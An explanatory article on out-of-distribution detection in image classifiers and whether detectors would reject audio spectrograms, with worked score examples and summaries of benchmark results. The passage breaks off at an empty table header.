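# Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers: why audio and other non-image data can be missed

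## How a sound can reach an image classifier, and how detectors decide what to reject

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The list comes from the training data, so a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object can return only ten labels, one for each of its known classes. In use, it will also receive pictures of things outside the list, and occasionally an array of numbers that is not a picture of anything. Two overlapping research fields, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, study how to notice and reject such inputs.

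Engineers routinely draw sounds as spectrograms, which are pictures with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. A spectrogram can have exactly the same dimensions as a photograph, so an image classifier can accept it as input. A detector may not reject it, even though it looks very different from a photograph, because the result depends on what the detector measures.

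### From pixels to a label

An image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck, is 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Just before the end, it has reduced the image to a feature vector, typically a few hundred numbers long. Training shapes these numbers only to help tell the known classes apart.

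The final layer turns the feature vector h into one raw score per class, the logit. For class k the network has learned a list of weights wₖ, as long as h, and a constant bₖ:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

and the classifier returns the class with the largest one. There is no exit anywhere in this chain. The probabilities always sum to 1, so with ten classes the largest is at least 0.1 whatever the input was, and the class that has it becomes the answer. Nothing in the array records whether the numbers came from a camera or a microphone.

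*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) traces the problem to the closed-set assumption that every test input belongs to one of the training classes. A classifier built on this assumption divides the whole input space among the known classes, including regions very far from any training example. The survey gives the example of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, that separates bicycles from airplanes with a flat boundary. It labels an unknown object far out on the airplane side "airplane", and its confidence increases with the object's distance from the boundary.

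### Turning one second of speech into a picture

A digital recording is a waveform, a long row of air pressure measurements. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a widely used collection of 105,829 recordings of 35 short words. Each recording is at most a second long and has one channel with 16,000 measurements (samples) per second, so a full second is a row of 16,000 numbers. It contains no frequencies above 8 kHz, half the sampling rate, as RStudio's *Audio classification with Keras* (2019) demonstrates on the same dataset.

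To get from the row to a picture, software first cuts it into short overlapping windows. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *AST*, a network that classifies sounds from their spectrograms, use windows of 25 milliseconds and start a new one every 10 milliseconds. At 16 kHz that means 400 samples per window and a step of 160. The first window covers samples 1 to 400, the next 161 to 560, and so on. The last full window starts after 97 steps, since 97 × 160 + 400 = 15,920 and another step would run past the end. That gives 98 full windows, with 80 samples left over. (Gong and colleagues count 100 columns per second, which is simply the number of 10-millisecond steps.)

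A Fourier transform then measures how strongly each frequency is present in each window. A 400-sample window gives 201 frequencies, spaced 40 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Software usually keeps the strengths and discards the phase, which is the timing of each wave within the window.

The software next groups these frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch, with finer distinctions among low notes than high ones. One common formula converts a frequency f in hertz to 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) mel. By that formula, 1,000 Hz is 1,000 mel and 8,000 Hz is about 2,840, so the lowest eighth of the frequency range takes up about 35% of the picture's height. Gong and colleagues use 128 mel bands. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. Loud and quiet parts of speech differ so much in energy that the picture would otherwise be mostly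 black with a few bright specks.

The result is a grid of 128 by 98, or 12,544 grey values. A CIFAR-10 network needs 32 by 32, so the grid has to be shrunk, and each new pixel then blends about four bands and three windows, roughly 31 milliseconds of sound. The 16,000 original numbers are reduced to 1,024. Using spectrograms this small is ordinary practice. Microsoft's *Build the model*, a tutorial on recognising the words "yes" and "no", shrinks spectrograms from 124 by 129 to 32 by 32 and mentions the loss of time and frequency resolution. *pytorch speech commands*, by xuyuan and tugstugi for a 2017–18 speech-recognition competition, used 32 by 32 mel spectrograms with a network implementation that also served for CIFAR-10.

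The simplest way to fill the three colour channels is to copy the grey spectrogram into each of them. This gives 3,072 numbers, as many as the photograph had, though two thirds of them are duplicates. In *Rethinking CNN Models for Audio Classification*, Palanisamy, Singhania and Yao (2020) tried this and also tried filling each channel with a spectrogram made from a different window length, which worked better in their baseline tests. *ESResNet* (2020) splits the frequency range into three bands and gives each band its own channel. The values are then rescaled to the network's input range. These choices matter when testing a detector because a copied spectrogram is grey and the ESResNet version is colourful, so the same detector could well score them differently.

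All these projects went on to train their networks on sound. Palanisamy and colleagues started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, and then trained them on audio. On ESC-50, a set of 50 kinds of environmental sound, one of these networks reached 91.16% accuracy, against 72.50% when it started from random weights. The pretrained network's early layers changed little during the audio training. They suggest that filters which find the edges of objects also find the edges of high-energy regions in a spectrogram. If so, a spectrogram would produce plenty of activity in a photograph classifier. After retraining, though, their networks had sounds as known classes. The harder case is a photograph classifier that receives a spectrogram without any retraining, when its classes are still things like "airplane" and "truck".

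### Open-set recognition, OOD detection, and what counts as far

In open-set recognition, a system classifies inputs from known classes and rejects the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different source than the training data, which is called in-distribution. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard the two as largely the same problem, with different research conventions. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and treating the other four as unknown. OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as known and use other datasets as unknown. They also allow outside data during training, which open-set research discourages, and they cover a wider range of tasks.

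Under both definitions, the classifier should reject a spectrogram. Testing habits matter more than the definitions, because the usual open-set test contains only unknowns that look like the known classes. A good result on digits six to nine is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier will reject sound.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of data shift. In a semantic shift, the classes are new. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurry. Most researchers want the classifier to still answer "dog" in that case. The distinction is less clear for spectrograms. Warden's list of spoken words includes "bird", "cat" and "dog", which are all CIFAR-10 classes. If a photograph classifier receives the spectrogram of someone saying "dog" and returns "dog", a rule that compares labels would count the answer as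 correct, though surely it is right only by luck. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a definition that avoids this problem. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. Photograph collections contain practically nothing that looks like a spectrogram, so the spoken "dog" is OOD whatever the word means.

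Researchers further divide unknown inputs into near-OOD, which resemble the training data closely, and far-OOD, which differ from it plainly. They do not draw the line in the same place:

- In *OpenOOD* (2022), the predecessor of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, near-OOD data have new classes only, and far-OOD data also have an obviously different style. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses a similar rule, based on likeness of labels and styles.
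- *MultiOOD* (2024) reserves "near" for held-out classes of the same dataset and calls any other dataset "far".
- Zhang and colleagues go by content for CIFAR. For ImageNet, where a thousand varied classes make likeness hard to judge, they go by how well existing detectors perform.

Zhang and colleagues list iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, as far-OOD for ImageNet, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD. Grouping by performance needs the most care here, because if "far" means "easy for existing detectors to catch", then by definition they cannot miss a far input. A spectrogram is far from a photograph in content and style, but whether that makes it easy to detect has to be tested.

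### Three scores from the logits

A typical detector leaves the classifier alone and adds a rule on top. It computes a single score of familiarity for each input and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. The maximum logit skips the softmax and takes the largest raw score. The energy score uses all the logits together:

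E = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Low energy means familiar, so people usually report the negative energy, −E, to make higher values mean more familiar as with the other two. (The general formula has an extra parameter, the temperature, set to 1 here.)

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits (5, 1, 0). The exponentials are 148.41, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 152.13. The MSP is 148.41/152.13, about 0.98, and the negative energy is the logarithm of 152.13, about 5.02. For the logits (2, 1.9, 1.8) the exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 6.05, with a sum of 20.12, so the MSP is only 0.37 and the negative energy 3.00. All three scores rate the first input as more familiar. They come apart when one adds the same number to every logit, as in the last two rows here:

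| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (2, 1.9, 1.8) | 0.37 | 2 | 3.00 |
| (5, 4.9, 4.8) | 0.37 | 5 | 6.00 |
| (−3, −7, −8) | 0.98 | −3 | −2.98 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP cannot distinguish the first row from the fourth, or the second from the third. A clear photograph of a dog might produce the third row if the known classes include three similar breeds. The evidence for all three breeds is strong, but because the classifier cannot separate them, MSP scores the picture as unfamiliar. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) raised this problem for classifiers with many classes and recommended using the maximum logit instead. With an ImageNet classifier and photographs of textures as the unknown inputs, the switch raised AUROC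 (a measure of how well a score separates known from unknown, explained below) from 80% to 87%. In a small CIFAR-10 comparison, it made little difference (90.08% against 90.22%).

The fourth row is more worrying for strange inputs because no class has much support, yet one happens to lead and the MSP is 0.98. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a milder real example. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99. No sensible threshold would separate those scores. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

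The algebra behind this is short. The logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both of those tend to be higher for familiar inputs, and MSP subtracts one from the other and loses part of the signal. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that energy follows the probability density of the training data, since training pushes the energy of training examples down. I find that weaker than their measurements would suggest, for

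 the training loss stays the same when one adds the same number to every logit, while the energy changes, so the loss alone does not fix the overall level on which the energy score relies. The measurements themselves are good but uneven. Across six unknown datasets the share of unknown inputs that slipped past the CIFAR-10 detector fell from 51.04% with MSP to 33.01% with energy, yet on textures the AUROC dropped from 88.50% to 85.22%.

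Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 detection methods in 2023 and found that none was best on every dataset. The maximum logit remains a serious baseline. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) improves on it on ImageNet by adding some of the other large logits.

Other detectors work one step earlier, using cosine, Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an input's feature vector is from those of the training data. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists several variants, which compare the input with its nearest training examples or with the centre of each class.

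### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Each of these scores needs a threshold, which in practice comes from in-distribution data alone because nobody has a representative sample of everything unknown. Liu and colleagues set it so that a high fraction of familiar inputs pass. Mahdavi and Carvalho call the choice of threshold the critical part of the approach, because a strict one also rejects photographs that differ only slightly from the training set.

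An invented example shows how researchers measure a detector's performance. A classifier processes twenty test photographs and five spectrograms, and the detector scores each one by its maximum softmax probability (MSP). Ten photographs score 0.98, nine score 0.85 and one scores 0.40. The spectrograms score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30.

AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The 20 photographs and five spectrograms form 100 pairs. All 20 photographs score higher than the spectrogram at 0.30, 19 score higher than each of those at 0.50 and 0.60, and ten score higher than each of those at 0.90 and 0.95. The photograph scores higher in 78 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

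FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. To accept 19 of the 20 photographs, the threshold must be 0.85. At that threshold, the detector also accepts two of the five spectrograms, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC depends only on how scores rank, so a score can be a very poor measure of confidence and still work as a detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of its top class was 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. A fixed rule such as "accept anything above 0.9" would have failed badly on the same data.

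FPR95 is easy to misread because papers define it in two ways. Liu and colleagues count in-distribution inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, rejecting at least 95% of the five spectrograms means rejecting all five. The detector must then reject every input that scores 0.95 or less, including ten of the twenty photographs, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50% under this definition.

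## Direct tests with inputs that are not ordinary photographs

A direct test would give a few thousand spectrograms to a classifier trained on photographs and count how many each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary test photographs. A brief search found no published study that does this, though one may exist. Researchers have tested detectors on flat colours, stripes, noise and altered photographs, and in one recent case on images of cars given to a classifier of apple leaves. Some of these inputs resemble spectrograms more than others, and a detector that handles one kind easily can fail completely on another.

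### Studies that use sound, but not on a photograph classifier

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) covers photographs and speech, but with separate networks. It uses two ResNets (a common type of convolutional network) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a much smaller network for spectrograms of Warden's spoken words. In *AP-OOD* (2026), a transformer learns to recognise seven kinds of machine from spectrograms of their noise, and eight other kinds serve as the unknowns. The known classes for both the speech network and the transformer are sounds, so these tests do not show how a classifier trained on photographs responds to audio.

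The standard benchmarks don't cover non-image data either. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, *OpenOOD* uses handwritten digits, items of clothing, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. These are all pictures, though the digits and clothing look a little like a spectrogram because they are grey or white shapes on black.

### Seventeen tests that any detector should pass

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built a test collection called NINCO for ImageNet classifiers. Its main part holds 5,879 photographs of 64 kinds of thing outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The three authors looked through every picture by hand, having found known objects in many older test sets. They also published 17 "unit tests", a term from software engineering for small checks that a working program should always pass. Each test consists of 400 computer-made images, and a detector fails it when its FPR95,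 the share it accepts, is above 10%. The images fall into four rough groups:

- Flat colour (four tests): all black, all white, a random grey, or a random colour.
- Stripes (four tests): three stripes in random colours, three stripes with each colour channel either fully on or fully off, and 4 to 20 stripes in random colours, horizontal in one test and vertical in another.
- Unstructured noise (four tests): every colour value drawn independently, in three different ways, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled.
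- Blurred noise (five tests): three versions of heavily blurred noise, blurred versions of the shuffled photographs, and "blobs", which are soft bright patches on a dark background.

The 400 black images differ only in size. A classifier rescales images to a fixed size, so these are effectively one input repeated 400 times, and a detector accepts either all of them or none.

Several of the detectors in this comparison work on the feature vector h. The Mahalanobis detector computes the average feature vector μ of each known class and measures the distance from h to the nearest one as

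(h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ

where Σ describes how the training features vary around their class averages. A small step in a direction in which they hardly vary counts as a large distance. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the same kind of distance to the average of the whole training set. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds the directions in which training features mostly vary, measures how much of h lies outside them, and turns that remainder into an extra logit for "unknown". The nearest-neighbour detector scales all feature vectors to length one and takes the distance to the 1,000th closest training example. The cosine detector takes the largest cosine between h and a class average, and relative cosine puts those cosines through a softmax first.

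Here is how many of the 17 tests each detector failed with four of the networks:

| Detector | ViT | ConvNeXt | BiT | DeiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Maximum logit | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Energy | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| ViM | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
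| Relative cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ViT and DeiT3 are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to each other, while ConvNeXt and BiT are convolutional networks. The ViT, ConvNeXt and BiT models here were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, but the DeiT3 model was trained only on the standard 1,000 classes.

BiT and DeiT3 give almost opposite results. With BiT, the three scores computed from logits fail most of the tests (MSP accepts 93% of the blurred shuffled photographs), while every distance-based detector passes them all. With DeiT3, energy passes every test, but Mahalanobis distance accepts every flat image and at least 96% of the images in each stripe test. How well a detector handles far-OOD inputs therefore depends on the network, though some detectors have a much better record than others. Across 26 networks,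 ViM and both Mahalanobis detectors each failed more than one test on at least 21, while each of the two cosine detectors did so on seven.

The ConvNeXt results show how narrow a failure can be. On images of a single random colour, ViM accepts 0.5% and Mahalanobis distance 2.8%, so both clearly pass. But both accept every black, white and grey image. A random colour is rarely close to black, white or grey, so the random-colour test alone would have missed this failure. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt trained on only the 1,000 classes. With that network, both detectors accept every single-colour image, while MSP accepts none. On images with many horizontal stripes, ViM accepts 98.0%, Mahalanobis distance 87.5% and MSP 60.5%.

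With DeiT3, a detector can do comparatively well on difficult photographs and still fail on these images, which should be easier. Energy accepts on average 87.6% of the unknown photographs in each NINCO class, which makes it nearly useless on them, yet it passes all 17 tests. Relative Mahalanobis accepts far fewer of the photographs (59.4%) but fails 14 tests. Relative cosine accepts the fewest, 56.9%, and fails only one test, so the same detector can do comparatively well on both.

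The best detector on the photographs overall, Mahalanobis distance with the ViT, passes all 17 tests and accepts 27.5% of the photographs on average. It still accepts 98% of the photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which the network tends to mistake for a sea lion. MSP with the same network also passes all 17 tests but accepts 51.9% of the photographs. Passing the tests is therefore a minimal requirement, and surprisingly many combinations of detector and network fail to meet it.

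A network with high accuracy on known classes can still fail these tests. An EfficientNet that labels 86.8% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, among the highest figures in the comparison, fails 15 tests with Mahalanobis distance and none with cosine. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, can classify without any training on ImageNet labels by comparing a picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". When CLIP is used this way, the plain cosine score fails 15 tests with one CLIP network and 14 with a larger one. Applying a softmax to the same cosines reduces the failures to one and zero, respectively.

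These are networks from 2023 and earlier, and newer ones could well behave differently.

### How much the artificial images resemble sound

The black images have the most direct counterpart in audio. A silent recording has no energy in any frequency band, so its spectrogram is a single flat shade, which is black under a common choice of scaling. The spectrogram of a short word surrounded by silence is flat over much of its area. If the pretrained ConvNeXt were given a pure black spectrogram of a silent recording, ViM and Mahalanobis distance would accept it. This inference about silence is as close as the published results come to an answer about sound.

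Stripes and blobs resemble real recordings more loosely. A steady hum appears as horizontal lines, and a spoken word shrunk to a small picture looks like soft bright patches on a dark background, but the test stripes have equal widths and random colours, and the blobs are colourful too. MSP fails the blob test with two transformers that started from CLIP and were then trained on ImageNet, accepting 18.0% and 17.5% of the blob images. This is the only test it fails with either network.

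A spectrogram's lack of colour may make it harder to detect. When software copies a grey spectrogram into all three channels, every pixel is a shade of grey. Of the 17 tests, only black, white and grey share this property by design, and they are the three that ConvNeXt fails outright with ViM and Mahalanobis distance. The fourth failure is on noise with every channel fully on or off, and the two detectors accept about 42% of it. The cause may instead be that the black, white and grey images are uniform, but the collection contains no grey stripes or grey noise that could separate the two explanations.

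### Noise images and ODIN

Noise was already a common test before NINCO. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used it to try out a detector called ODIN, which changes MSP in two ways. It first divides all logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

Sₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …)

Liang and colleagues allowed values of T up to 1,000. At such temperatures, the numbers inside the exponentials are tiny, exp(x) is almost exactly 1 + x, and with N classes the top probability becomes approximately

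(1/N) × (1 + (largest logit − average logit)/T)

The score then ranks inputs by how far the largest logit exceeds the average one. This helps where MSP saturates. The logits (12, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both have an MSP of 1.0000 to four decimal places, but the largest logit exceeds the average by 8 in the first case and by 13.3 in the second. Adding the same number to every logit still doesn't change the score, so ODIN, like MSP, can't detect such a shift.

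ODIN also alters the image before scoring it, shifting every colour value by the same small amount, at most 0.004, in whichever direction raises the top probability. This tends to raise the probability more for photographs of known classes than for unknown inputs.

Liang and colleagues made 10,000 images of uniform noise, in which every colour value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and 10,000 of Gaussian noise. The Gaussian values come from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, cut off at 0 and 1. About 31% of such values fall below 0 and another 31% above 1, so roughly 62% of the colour values end up fully off or fully on. It is a very harsh kind of noise. The table gives the FPR95, first with MSP and then with ODIN, and adds shrunken ImageNet photographs for comparison:

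| Network and known classes | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 23.5% → 0.0% | 12.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 7.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 45.6% → 25.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.3% → 0.5% | 95.4% → 0.2% | 82.2% → 44.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.2% → 0.1% | 99.2% → 1.0% | 79.2% → 55.9% |

MSP rejects noise more easily than unknown photographs when the classifier is trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but less easily when it is trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, it accepts nearly all the noise, including 99.2% with a Wide ResNet. Anyone who had tested only the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 would have wrongly concluded that noise is not a problem.

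The AUROC in that worst case is 84.3%, which looks respectable. Both figures can be true if the noise images all have similar scores, above the lowest 5% of the CIFAR-100 photographs but below most of the rest. A stricter threshold might then have caught much of the noise, but it would also have rejected more ordinary photographs. When the unknown inputs are this uniform, a low FPR95 is a safer sign than a high AUROC, because AUROC can be high even when the detector fails at the threshold people actually use.

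ODIN's near-perfect figures come from tuning the detector separately for each unknown dataset. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each one and chose the temperature and shift size that worked best on them, so the detector that rejected noise had been tuned on noise. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly matters, which would make the problem smaller. Still, someone who wants to guard against unexpected inputs such as spectrograms can't tune the detector on them in advance.

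The later NINCO results suggest that noise has become easier to detect for only some networks. MSP rejects all the noise made up of fully on or fully off values when used with the pretrained ViT, but accepts 51.7% of it with BiT.

Noise images are a rather poor stand-in for sound because their pixels are independent of each other, as are their three colour channels. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram with 25-millisecond windows and 10-millisecond steps share 60% of their samples, so even a spectrogram of pure hiss has some structure from left to right. Spectrograms of speech have far more structure, in both directions.

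### Five kinds of unusual picture

In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) suspected that researchers had fitted their detectors to one kind of unknown input, photographs of new classes. Their benchmark, BROAD, has twelve datasets of five types, with ImageNet as the known data. Besides new classes, it includes adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail; synthetic images from two kinds of generator; and photographs corrupted by blur, noise, snow or excess brightness at the highest standard strength. For the fifth type, they built a new dataset of photographs that show objects from at least two known classes, such as a knife next to a hat, so that no single label is right.

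The figures below are AUROCs in percent, rounded, for a vision transformer:

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91 | 58 | 65 | 79 | 72 |
| ODIN | 92 | 52 | 63 | 80 | 71 |
| Energy | 96 | 60 | 66 | 84 | 71 |
| ViM | 96 | 57 | 61 | 80 | 68 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97 | 75 | 69 | 83 | 63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89 | 86 | 72 | 96 | 26 |

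Every detector here does well on new classes, the type that most earlier tests used, but results on the other types vary. Averaging the Mahalanobis distance over all layers gives the best results in the table for adversarial, synthetic and corrupted images. On pictures with several classes, however, its AUROC is 26%, far below chance, because it rates those pictures as more familiar than ordinary ones. ODIN, this time with fixed settings from earlier work, is barely better than MSP on new classes and worse on adversarial images. Both results are much weaker than its results on noise.

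The network matters here too. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of last-layer Mahalanobis distance on new classes is 72%, against 97% with the transformer.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues then combined several detectors. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of Gaussians, to the detectors' joint scores on ordinary images, and treated unusual combinations of scores as a sign of an unknown input. With the transformer, this raised the average AUROC over the five types from 78% for the best single detector to 84%. With the ResNet-50, it rose from 72% to 74%, a small gain for the extra work.

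Every image in BROAD is a picture of something, or at least started as one, so none is as unlike an ordinary photograph as a spectrogram is. The benchmark is still indirectly relevant to sound, because the BROAD paper concludes that current detectors are reliable only for the kinds of input they were designed for, and spectrograms are not among those.

### Cars shown to a classifier of apple leaves

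The tests described so far used general-purpose classifiers with varied classes. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested a specialised one, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to sort photographs of apple leaves into five groups: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 93.4%. The unknown inputs were 8,041 photographs of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. Shah expected the cars to be the easiest to reject.

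With MSP, the AUROC for cars was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, and FPR95 was 1.000, the worst possible value under either definition. MSP detected textures better, with an AUROC of 0.775, but FPR95 was still 0.942.

Switching to the energy score without retraining brought the AUROC to 0.516 for cars and 0.777 for textures. Shah calls this a meaningful improvement, but the results hardly justify that description, and the AUROC for flowers fell slightly. Shah got a much larger improvement by replacing the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, so that an input can score low on all of them. This raised the AUROC for cars to 0.751 without using any examples of unknown inputs.

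The results were even better when Shah also trained the network on 1,600 photographs of miscellaneous objects, none of them from the three test sets. Fine-tuning the network to give these photographs high energy raised the AUROC for cars to 0.938 and lowered FPR95 to 0.306. Training it with a sixth class for "unknown" gave an AUROC of at least 0.999 on all three sets. Shah leaves the sixth-class method out of the ranking because it needs labelled unknown inputs from the start of training. This seems a little unfair, since the energy method used the same 1,600 photographs.

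The study covers one network and one crop, and its car images are still photographs. In one respect, though, the test is closer to the case of sound than the noise tests are, because the inputs are real recordings of the world, with edges and structure, and are unrelated to the classifier's task. The detector did no better than chance, although a person would never confuse a car with a diseased leaf.

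Shah also measured the cosine distance from each test picture to its five nearest neighbours among the training leaves. With flowers as the unknown inputs and no retraining, this gave an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.58 for MSP. Elsewhere, the paper gives the MSP figure for flowers as 0.415. The two MSP figures add up to about 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the score. Either way, the network's feature vectors held information about unfamiliarity that its probabilities didn't show.

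## Why a very different input can receive a familiar score: theory and measurements of features

In Shah's experiment with apple leaves, the feature vectors contained evidence that the flowers were unusual, but the final layer lost most of it. A network can also lose such evidence earlier, between the pixels and the feature vector, and then no detector that uses only the feature vector can recover it.

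### What survives on the way to the score

If a photograph of a truck and the spectrogram of a spoken word produce the same feature vector h, the final layer computes the same logits for both. MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance then each give the two inputs the same score, as would any other score computed only from h. Exact matches must be rare, but near matches are almost as hard to tell apart, because most scores change only slightly when h does.

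The final layer also discards information. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, and with ten classes its last layer computes ten weighted sums of them. These sums depend on at most ten independent directions, so the feature vector h can move along at least 502 others without changing any logit. Detectors that work on h can use this movement, which is invisible to scores computed from logits.

Training does little to make a network keep information it doesn't need for labeling images. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, expresses the minimum in bits. Naming one of k classes takes log₂ k bits, rounded up, which is four bits for ten classes and ten for a thousand. A CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. In principle, a network could discard nearly all the information in an image and still label it correctly, although real networks keep far more than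 the minimum.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how confident the resulting mistakes can be. They trained a LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to tell CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks, and then gave it photographs of dogs. It labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, and its confidence had nearly the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no threshold could have separated the two. The dogs evidently had whatever features this network uses to tell a truck from a car. They did not have to look anything like trucks for this to happen, although a network with only two classes is an extreme case, since one with a thousand needs many more features to tell its classes apart.

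### Along a ray, one logit outgrows the rest

A network's arithmetic can also produce high confidence far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks that use ReLU, a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero: σ(t) = max(0, t).

For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches between these two states, the whole network reduces to one linear formula for the logits,

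zₖ = vₖ · x + aₖ

where x is the input array, and the weights vₖ and constants aₖ depend only on which ReLUs are on. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so it has finitely many on-off patterns. Each pattern holds in a region of the input space with flat sides and no dents, a convex polytope.

Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing factor α. The inputs αx lie on a straight ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a region without dents can never re-enter it, so the ray crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one for good. From there on,

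zₖ = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

and every logit is a straight line in α. The class with the largest slope vₖ · x eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns that growing lead into a probability that approaches 1. If three logits have slopes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and constants 0, 1 and 2, they are 5, 4 and 4 at α = 10, and the MSP is 0.58. At α = 50 they are 25, 16 and 12, and the MSP is 0.9999.

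The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region, a very mild condition. It covers convolutional networks with residual connections and pooling, but not vision transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only means that the input must be further along the ray to reach the same confidence. The problem comes from this kind of network rather than from classification itself. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, which adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those examples.

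They conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is right for MSP but too strong for the maximum logit and energy. The theorem only requires one slope to be larger than the others, so all of them may be negative. With slopes of −0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, the MSP still approaches 1, but the largest logit falls without limit, and a threshold on it would reject the input.

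### Valid pixels and decibels

The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary images, because their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, while α has no upper limit. To measure how much scaling was needed for high confidence, Hein and colleagues ran 10,000 trials in which they multiplied an image of uniform noise by α until a network was 99.9% confident. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence. They repeated both tests on networks they had trained to give low confidence on blurred noise and on the nearby variations of it that produced the highest confidence.

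| Known classes | Median α, ordinary training | Still over 95% after clipping | Median α, noise training | Still over 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
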